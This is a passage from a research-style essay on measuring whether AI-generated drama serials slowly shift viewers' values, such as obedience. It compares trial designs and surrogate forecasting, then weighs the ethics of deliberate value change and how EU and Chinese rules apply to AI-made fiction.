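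Participants also may not watch what researchers assign them. If only 60% of a group watches its serial, the average difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of the true effect, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²). Excluding people who stopped watching would reduce the number needed but bias the comparison, since those who keep watching a serial about obedience may have already liked its moral.

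Viewers also talk to people in the comparison group. If a viewer persuades her sister, who is in that group, the difference between the groups shrinks even though the serial's total influence has grown. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole communities to one group or the other, but this has the drawback shown in the last column of the table.

Wars, recessions and new laws also move values, which is mainly a problem for designs without random assignment.

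People's answers can also change when their values haven't. Someone who has watched 300 episodes about extremely dutiful children might tell Schwartz's interviewers that she is less obedient than she used to say, because her idea of obedience has changed. Asking people to rate the same few fictional families each time would help show whether they had started using the scale differently.

The timing of a survey also matters. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked with an AI for at most ten minutes gave more weight to personal concerns afterwards (d = 0.37 to 0.51), although the AI didn't name any values or argue for anything. The shift had receded by the next task. A researcher who surveyed viewers just after the final episode might find a similarly brief shift and report it as the result of six months' viewing.

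### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised viewing for months | Effect of extra viewing on volunteers | Millions of dollars if researchers pay for viewing time | Too short and small for slow effects |
| Platform hold-out | Effect of adding AI serials to one app | Low for the platform | The company controls the test and its publication |
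| Staggered regional release | Effect on whole communities | Low for the platform, plus large surveys | Too few regions |
| Panel linked to viewing logs | Which changes follow which viewing | Moderate, but for many years | People and algorithms choose the viewing |
| Repeated message system analysis | What the stories contain | Low | No information about viewers |
| Surrogate index | A forecast of the late effect | Low once long-term data exist | Strong assumptions |

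The trial that paid Fox viewers to watch CNN is the best model for studies that randomise what people watch. It had 763 participants, 40% of them in the CNN group, according to The Independent's *Fox viewers transformed after watching CNN for 30 days, report finds*. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.15 with a good baseline survey, so the trial could easily have missed a change of 0.1 in attitudes to race or policing.

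A six-month version with 1,140 people per group, each paid $15 an hour to watch seven hours a week, would cost about $6 million in payments to viewers alone. Even the original study was expensive for academics. News Literacy Matters (2022) reports that limited funding kept the researchers from also paying CNN viewers to watch Fox.

Platforms have far more people and could use a hold-out group, a random set of users from whom the company withholds a change. If Hongguo, with 168 million daily users, kept AI dramas from 1% of them and 2.5% of that group answered a survey, it would have 42,000 answers, enough to detect an effect of 0.02. But AI dramas might drive some users away, and those who remained in the two groups would then no longer be comparable. Users in the hold-out group could also watch AI dramas on other apps.

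*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies run such tests, based on a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities. Big platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for longer. These tests measure outcomes such as how often users return, but companies could also survey the users in them about their values.

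The experts mostly agreed that a long test rarely reverses the direction of a short one, but they named content quality as one exception. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A change in what stories are like seems closer to the Facebook case than to an interface change such as a new button.

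A staggered release, in which the platform introduces AI serials in a random half of its regions a year before the rest, would capture effects that spread through conversations between viewers and their neighbours. However many people researchers interview in each region, they need at least 15.7 × ρ / d² regions per group, where ρ is the share of variation in attitudes that lies between regions and d is the effect in standard deviations. With a ρ of 0.01, that is about 16 regions for an effect of 0.1 and 390 for an effect of 0.02. Surveying the same regions before the release would lower these numbers, perhaps a lot, because regional averages tend to be stable. Past natural experiments had thousands of towns to compare, but a platform can restrict an app by country or state much more easily than by town.

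Panels linked to viewing logs would follow the same people for years and record their viewing hours instead of relying on their guesses. Akbulut and colleagues recommend statistical models that test whether a change in one thing comes before a change in another. Those models wouldn't remove the influence of the recommendation system, which already responds to what each person likes. A 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, described by Sigerson and colleagues, shows how serious this sort of problem can be. The experiment randomly varied the number of advertisements, and researchers used the results to check several methods that don't use random assignment. Even with repeated measurements and detailed controls, those methods were often wrong, sometimes even about the direction of the effect.

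*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that panels and diaries are hard to scale up, and that late outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model's behaviour. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, want to combine social scientists' measures with automated language analysis so that developers notice changes in users as they happen. This should work better for companion chatbots than for serials, because chatbot users leave a written record and most viewers do not.

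The cheapest design is to count what happens in AI-generated stories, though this measures the possible cause and not any effect on viewers' values. Repeating the count for every new model would show when the stories changed. If characters were rewarded for obedience much more often in a new model's stories, researchers would know when to look for a change in viewers.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

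Korobkova and colleagues suggest treating early shifts in knowledge and attitudes as signs of progress towards a change in culture. That is reasonable only if the early shifts predict the late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when such a prediction is valid. In the simplest case, it is

late effect = Σ (effect on early outcome × how strongly that outcome predicts the late one)

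Suppose that after two months a serial has raised the perceived norm of obedience by 0.10 standard deviations and approval of strict schools by 0.05. Suppose also that in a separate long-running survey these two answers predict how highly people value obedience five years later, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The forecast is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients at random. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Setting that result aside, the researchers used data from three other places to learn how people's employment, earnings and benefits in the first few quarters predicted their average employment over nine years. They then applied that relationship to the early data from Riverside.

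| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, assuming that the early effect would continue gave an estimate almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index gave an estimate very close to the true effect.

The method needs random or nearly random assignment in the experiment. It also assumes surrogacy, meaning that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the measured early outcomes, and comparability, meaning that the early outcomes predict the late one equally well in the experiment and in the other data. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails completely and the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

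A serial would probably violate surrogacy, the assumption that a treatment affects the late outcome only through what the early survey measures. People who like the serial keep watching after that survey, and *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods estimate the late effects of short treatments, not of continuing ones. Some effects also depend on later events. For example, a 1985 survey of Italian viewers could not have measured their response to the news bulletins that Mediaset added in 1991.

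It is also doubtful that survey scores and experimental scores are comparable. In ordinary surveys, a high score for a value this year predicts a high score next year, mostly because both reflect a settled outlook. A high score in an experiment may be a brief reaction. If researchers applied an index with the Dutch correlation of 0.53 as its weight to the results of the ten-minute conversations in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, they would forecast a lasting effect of roughly 0.2 to 0.27, but the actual effect had already receded by the next task.

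The forecast can even have the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers use a service much more and wavering ones slightly less. Average use rises at first, but more people eventually leave. A serial might similarly please parents who already favour obedience while slowly putting off everyone else.

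Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched known long-term results. No such library exists for values, because nobody has run the long experiments needed to check an index. Sigerson and colleagues similarly conclude that, for platforms, even a few long experiments are valuable for checking forecasts from short ones.

### Simulated audiences

Researchers could get results much faster by replacing the viewers with language models. They would give each model a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old nurse with two sons, and ask it Schwartz's questions before and after showing it 300 episodes. They could simulate ten thousand viewers within a week.

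All ten thousand simulated viewers would be answers from one model, though, so any mistake it made about how nurses react would recur in all of them. Leading models also weigh moral concerns differently from the American public. And if the same company's model wrote the serial, the simulated viewers might share its default leanings and therefore show no reaction to the plot.

The more basic problem is that there is no record of what three years of AI serials do to people, so a simulation of their effects can't be checked the way a simulated election can be checked against the vote. A model trained on fifty years of cultivation research might predict only what Gerbner would have predicted. Testing it against old trials would also show little about its accuracy, because its training data probably included their results.

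Researchers could still use simulated viewers to prepare for a trial. The simulated responses might show that one version of a script is confusing, or point to side effects that the researchers should ask real people about. Researchers could test the simulation's forecasts more fairly by recording them before a real trial ends and comparing them with its results.

### Access to data

Most of the better designs need records that only companies have, and those records have become harder to get. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

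The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of these data. This right applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These have included ChatGPT, as a search engine, since August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40, researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts. For internal data, they have to apply through a national regulator, usually the Irish one, because most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland.

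The internal route has been open since 29 October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cited a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who said regulators still hadn't approved any. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, show that they are studying a systemic risk to the EU, and apply separately for each platform.

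If the route starts to work, it could be very useful, because researchers have asked for the results of companies' own experiments, which might include hold-outs that nobody outside the companies has seen. But the law can only provide data that a company holds. If a company never asked users about obedience, researchers would have to survey users themselves and get their permission to link the answers to viewing records. Users can also download their own records and donate them, which avoids going through the regulator, but the people who volunteer are unusual. China's drama apps, which have the largest audiences for AI serials, are mostly outside the law's reach.

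### A study that someone could run now

For a first trial, researchers could avoid the platforms by making their own serials, which AI has made much cheaper. A studio can now produce two versions of a serial with the same cast, settings and jokes, and change only which characters prosper. Gerbner had no nonviolent version of American television to compare with the real one.

The researchers would recruit adults without children at home and give them free access to an app with a month of unrelated AI dramas. Those who watched regularly and answered two baseline surveys would enter the trial. A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups for six months:

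- The story group watches serials in which obedience pays off in 80% of the plots that test it.
- The comparison group watches versions in which it pays off in half of them.
- The conversation group watches the same versions as the comparison group, and once a month also talks for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for obedience.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 among people who keep watching would require about 1,800 people per group, assuming a baseline correlation of 0.7, 30% dropout, and 80% of participants watching as assigned. Half an hour a night for six months is about 91 hours of drama. At Chinese production costs, two full versions would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, or less if they shared scenes. Five half-hour surveys at $20 an hour would add about $270,000. The study is affordable only if people watch for pleasure, because paying all 5,400 participants $15 an hour to watch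 would cost over $7 million.

Before the trial, coders who didn't know its purpose would check that the versions differed in the consequences of obedience and in little else. A pilot would test whether people enjoyed the versions equally. The researchers would state publicly in advance that their main outcome was how highly people value obedience a week after the last episode or conversation. They would also ask about perceived norms, beliefs about disobedient children, and several values that the serials weren't meant to affect. To measure behaviour, they could let participants divide a donation between a strict school and a permissive one.

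The researchers would compare participants by assigned group, whether or not they watched. They would also check for mainstreaming, in which the views of strict and lenient viewers converge. Six months after the serials ended, they would survey everyone again. If viewers keep 95% of a shift each month, about three-quarters of it should remain by then, and if they keep 40%, almost none should. If the original effect were 0.1, the trial would detect the remaining three-quarters only about half the time, so the follow-up would be informative but not decisive.

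About 2,200 other people would watch a single episode of either version and answer the same questions straight afterwards. This group would be roughly the size of a comparison in DeepMind's evaluation, so its results would show whether an ordinary one-session test would have detected any effect.

The results would favour the view that entertainment is a neglected danger if the story group ended at least 0.1 above the comparison group and kept most of the shift, and if the single-episode test showed no effect. An estimate near zero would favour the sceptics. With a margin of about 0.07 either way for people who kept watching, it would rule out an effect of 0.1 but not one of 0.03, and a slower build-up over years would remain possible. The results would support putting conversation first if the monthly conversations moved people further than 91 hours of serials did and the difference remained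 at the follow-up.

The results could also be mixed. For example, viewers might come to think that their neighbours value obedience without valuing it more themselves. The trial would leave out children and teenagers, whose values change most, and it would test a planned pattern rather than a model's default lean. To test the default lean, researchers would need to compare the model's ordinary stories with versions whose endings writers had evened out.

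### The ethics of shifting values on purpose

A trial like this does little harm if the effects are small and brief. Large, lasting effects would make the trial much more important, but they would also mean it had changed what some participants care about. Researchers can't know in advance which effects they will find, so an independent board could review the results after three months and stop the trial if the shift had passed an agreed limit.

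Participants can't give full consent without learning what the serials are meant to do. The researchers could tell them at the start that the stories may favour some values over others, that the surveys will ask about values, and that a full explanation will follow the last survey. This would make some viewers more guarded, though the audiences of openly educational dramas changed their behaviour anyway. The explanation at the end may not undo the change, because someone who now values obedience more may feel that she reached that view through her own thinking.

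Some of the consequences would fall on people who had not agreed to take part. A parent who came to value obedience more might punish a child more harshly, so the sketched trial excludes people with children at home. This makes the trial safer but less informative about parents. Consent is a bigger problem for a staggered release, because nobody can ask everyone in a region for it.

Companies already change what millions of people watch through thousands of experiments a year, mostly without asking about values. This makes some research designs easier to defend, though researchers would still need to ask permission. A hold-out only withholds something from one group. If researchers evened out a model's default endings for one group, nobody would see more of the pattern than ordinary customers already do. However, the contrast between the groups would be weaker, and if that halved the effect,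 the trial would need four times as many people.

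## When slow value change is wrong and which rules reach it

Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to turn readers against slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks she wronged the readers she persuaded. So it can't be wrong in itself to change people's values through fiction, even on purpose. Anyone who objects to AI serials that make a public more obedient has to say what else is wrong with them. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several answers, which often disagree about the same story. Four cases help to show why:

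- A health ministry pays for a serial that encourages HIV testing, and says so in the opening titles.
- A government secretly pays for an AI cartoon, aimed at another country, in which voting never changes anything.
- A model writes thousands of family serials in which obedient children prosper, though nobody chose that pattern.
- A platform's feed recommends whatever will keep each person watching longest.

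### Six tests of wrongful influence

**Hidden purpose.** Cohen (2023) draws on the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. The cartoon's viewers don't know that anyone is trying to put them off voting, while the health serial's viewers know what the ministry wants. The obedience serials are harder to classify because nobody notices their influence, but they have no purpose to hide. If unnoticed influence were enough to make a story wrong, the Brazilian novelas that showed small families would be wrong too.

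**Bypassing reason.** The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulators themselves accept. On this account, a writer who sincerely thinks disobedience is dangerous can frighten viewers with a boy lost in fog without manipulating them. An official who pays for the cartoon is manipulating people if he privately believes that voting works, but may not be if he is sincere. A stricter test would rule out any influence that keeps people from arguing back. Absorbing stories often do that, so Stowe's novel would fail too. She might reply that it gave readers a reason they had lacked, by showing them what it was like to have a child sold.

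One way to judge a slow change in values is by whether it harms the audience. This helps with voting, because people who stop voting lose a say in how they are governed, and with HIV testing, because people who get tested can get treatment. It doesn't help much with obedience until people agree on how much obedience is good for them, which is usually what they disagree about.

**Concentration of control.** Even a benign influence can be worrying if one company or government could redirect it. Although nobody chose the model's default lean, its developer could deliberately change it next year, which would alter thousands of serials at once.

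**Loss of variety** differs from concentrated control. Competing companies' models can write nearly the same story, while a single company's feed can show every user something different.

**Later endorsement.** The philosopher John Christman holds that a value is a person's own if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to hold it. This test allows for ordinary upbringing, since parents change their children's values without asking and many of the children are later glad. But a viewer who has come to prize obedience by watching serials will judge them by her new values. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by also asking people beforehand whether they would accept such a change. If people refuse beforehand but approve afterwards, the test gives no clear answer.

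| Test | Open health serial | Secret state cartoon | Default lean | Feed tuned for viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden purpose | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if users know how it works |
| Bypassing reason | Disputed | Depends on the sponsor's sincerity | Disputed | Fails if it exploits compulsive habits |
| Harm to the audience | Passes if the advice is sound | Probably fails | Depends on the value | Fails for people who watch more than they want to |
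| Concentration of control | Passes if it has rivals | Passes if it has rivals | Fails if a few models write most stories | Fails if one platform dominates |
| Loss of variety | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on users' tastes |
| Later endorsement | Probably passes | Probably fails | Unclear | Unclear |

The tests conflict most clearly when a secret sponsor has a good message. If the cartoon truthfully told viewers that a vaccine was safe, it would pass the test of harm but still fail the test of hidden purpose. People who care mainly about honesty would object to it, but those who care mainly about results might not.

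The default lean passes the test of hidden purpose, the easiest one to apply, but it could still narrow what people watch more than any cartoon could. It is perhaps bad rather than wrong, since nobody has mistreated anyone. That changes once the developer has counted how often obedience pays off in the endings. Keeping the lean is then a choice, and so is removing it, because somebody has to decide how often obedience should pay off instead.

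### Edutainment and the charge of paternalism

Makers of edutainment usually name their sponsors, and audiences often share the makers' aims, as in Uganda. Ordinary entertainment isn't neutral either. If novelas can affect how many children people have without anyone intending it, a sponsor can argue that it is better to think about such effects in advance.

Critics call this paternalist. The sponsor decides what is good for viewers, then chooses a story partly because viewers are less likely to argue with it than with a leaflet. This criticism is weakest when a serial helps people do what they already want, as when Mexican viewers rushed to sign up for reading classes. It is strongest when the sponsor wants to change what people want, such as how many children to have, because a Tanzanian couple who want six children have not made a mistake that an official can simply correct.

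The charge of paternalism doesn't fit every serial. Paternalism means overriding people's judgement for their own good, but the dramas about forced marriage, wife-beating and ethnic violence were largely meant to protect other people. The better objection to those dramas is that foreign organisations, which viewers can't vote out, often help pay for them. Sponsors could partly answer this objection by letting local people help choose the aims, and by not requiring people to watch a drama to get something else, such as a free film.

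Openly sponsored edutainment seems acceptable when viewers can easily avoid it and other stories present opposing views. Both conditions would matter more if AI let one sponsor produce thousands of serials.

### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 prohibits an AI system for manipulation only if all of the following are true:

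1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold, but adds that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission tells regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

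Article 5 can cover an influence even if it works slowly. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, includes harms "accumulated over time", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But Article 5 concerns decisions and behaviour, so a change in values alone isn't enough. Somebody also has to link the resulting behaviour to the AI system.

If 10 million parents watched the obedience serials and one in a thousand started hitting a child as a result, 10,000 children would be hit. That is certainly significant harm, but hardly any family could show that the serials caused it. If 10% of parents already hit their children, the serials would raise that share to 10.1%. A trial would need about 1.4 million parents per group to detect that increase reliably.

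Of the four cases, the feed is the most likely to fall under Article 5, because an AI system selects what each viewer sees and could exploit compulsive habits. The cartoon's makers deceive viewers about who is paying, but the finished cartoon isn't an AI system, so a regulator would have to argue that making it counts as using one in a prohibited way. Article 5 almost certainly doesn't cover a diffuse shift caused by a default lean, because the lean involves no obvious manipulative technique.

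Critics saw these gaps while the Act was still a draft. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommended adding societal harm to the listed harms. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed extending the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, which would have brought it closer to covering values. The final text mentions harm to groups of people but adopts neither proposal in full.

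*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that a gap remains because EU law focuses on identifiable harm to individuals and so misses the combined effect of many lawful design decisions. The board wants regulators to spell out how large platforms' existing duty to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act applies to influence on behaviour, without proposing a new law. That seems more promising than stretching Article 5, because a platform can assess a risk to the public without identifying a victim.

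### What Article 50 requires of AI-made fiction

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under it, developers must put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

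Viewers don't see these marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally must also tell viewers about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic drama with AI-generated actors would probably count. A video of mice arguing about cheese would not, so the secret state cartoon could avoid a visible label by using talking animals.

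A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The makers must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission says whether a work is "evidently" of this kind depends on its style, where people see it and what they expect. The ordinary labelling rules apply to works that are both informative and creative. A serial on a drama app would normally qualify for the lighter duty, but a fake documentary would not.

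Written fiction needs no visible label, because the duty to label text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. If a model wrote the obedience serials and human actors performed them, viewers would probably see no label, even though the model determined how the stories ended. A drama written by a human but performed by AI-generated actors would usually need a label.

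The marks also don't identify the sponsor. The European Commission says they concern how the content was made, not who made it. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. The cartoon might count as a political advertisement if it was clearly about an election, but a romance that quietly favoured obedience would not.

### What China's rules steer towards

China regulates values in fiction directly. Its Measures for the Development of Micro-Dramas, which took effect on 1 September 2026, require producers to follow the "correct" political direction and values and to put social benefit first (text in 新京报, *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行*, 2026). Dramas with large budgets, or about subjects such as politics, religion or the police, need an official filing before production and a licence before release. Their producers must file again if they change the main characters'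 roles or the overall direction of the story. Mid-budget dramas on ordinary subjects need official approval before release, and platforms review the cheapest ones.

In China, every episode of an AI-made drama must carry a visible label. Platforms must also regularly audit their algorithms, recommend good dramas first and avoid models that encourage addiction, according to 法治日报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》施行划出11条内容红线* (2026). In May, regulators had already told platforms to require short-video uploaders to disclose fictional or AI-made material, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026).

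The measures ban 11 kinds of content, including material that disparages traditional Chinese culture, denies revolutionary culture, or promotes superstition, discrimination or the worship of money. The national regulator also controls what proportion of micro-dramas platforms show, when they show them and which ones they promote. 高 (2026) urges creators to be guardians of values because every work shapes its audience's inner world, in *微短剧*, a commentary first published in the *People's Daily*. Chinese officials and commentators therefore already share much of the worry about slow influence, whatever the evidence for it.

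Regulators went further on 1 December 2026. Lu and Jiang (2026) report in *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* that platforms must substantially reduce the share of dramas about domineering chief executives, rebirth, sweet romance, revenge and time travel, and must not artificially promote them. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* is a time-travel story. By the end of the year, platforms must also stop paying people to watch. Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026) adds that violators may have to suspend new episodes.

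Officials also offer rewards. Shanghai's *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施* offers up to 3 million yuan for micro-dramas, including AI ones, with good values, content and quality, which would pay for at least 30 typical AI productions. In April, the national regulator announced a campaign for dramas about the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s (GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Radio, Film, and Television has released the Micro-Drama* (2026)).

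The rules favour patriotism, tradition and restraint about money, but they don't simply favour obedience. Fewer stories about domineering chief executives could mean fewer stories in which a woman gives in to a powerful man. The limits on addictive recommendations address a real problem with feeds tuned for viewing time. But the rules let one regulator decide how common each kind of story should be, so they do badly on the test for concentrated control.

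### The free-expression objection

Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer, raised a practical version of the objection when the December campaign began. Guo said a wealthy character's "mere appearance" doesn't prove a drama promotes materialism, and that anyone who removes a drama should identify which scenes break which rule.

A default lean could never meet that standard, because no single story is at fault. If obedience is rewarded in 8,000 of 10,000 serials, a regulator would have to take down 6,000 of them to reach an even balance, and each writer could truthfully say that nothing was wrong with the story removed. The regulator would also have to assume that half is the right share. A government that could set the right share for obedience could also set it for loyalty to the government.

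It is only partly convincing to reply that there is no speaker to protect because nobody is expressing anything through a default lean. The studio still chose to release the serial, and viewers have an interest in choosing what to watch. The EU's lighter duty for artistic works also reflects concern about freedom of expression, although it only affects how makers disclose a deepfake.

The objection is strong against rules about which values a story may promote, but much weaker against rules that require governments to disclose what they paid for or large companies to publish statistics. Disclosure could endanger a satirist under a repressive government, who may depend on anonymity. A rule could avoid most of that danger by applying only to governments, political parties and other large sponsors.

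### Comparing the remedies

Sponsor disclosure addresses the secretly sponsored cartoon and barely restricts what anyone may say. It works best on sponsors who are already inclined to obey the law. A foreign ministry can pay through an intermediary, and investigators may not discover the payment until millions have watched. Disclosure also does nothing about a default lean, because no sponsor is behind it.

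AI labels are easier to enforce but give less useful information. They show how a cartoon was made, not who paid for it or what its stories have in common. They also may not make stories less absorbing, and in China, where most new micro-dramas are made with AI, they don't distinguish one title from many others. The technology site TechNode reports that China also puts a "Taihua" mark on licensed dramas in a special category, and that it stays on screen throughout each episode. This sign of official approval is useful only to viewers who trust the licensing body.

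Content audits are the best fit for the default lean. Independent auditors could count how often each kind of ending appears in every major model's stories, and in human-written ones for comparison. Choosing what to count is political, so several auditors with different politics would be better than one. They should publish their findings so that studios and viewers know what they are getting, but they should not order changes, because an official target for obedience would bring back the free-expression problem.

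Plural supply means giving audiences stories from many independent sources. A public fund could pay for stories that existing models and studios rarely produce, and platforms could let users choose between ranking systems. This increases variety without removing anything. However, people may ignore the alternatives, and whoever runs the fund gains influence. Using more AI companies wouldn't be enough, since their models already write similar stories. In the example of 10,000 serials, obedience turns out well in 8,000, so a fund would need 6,000 new stories in which disobedience turns out well to match them, and people would have to want to watch them.
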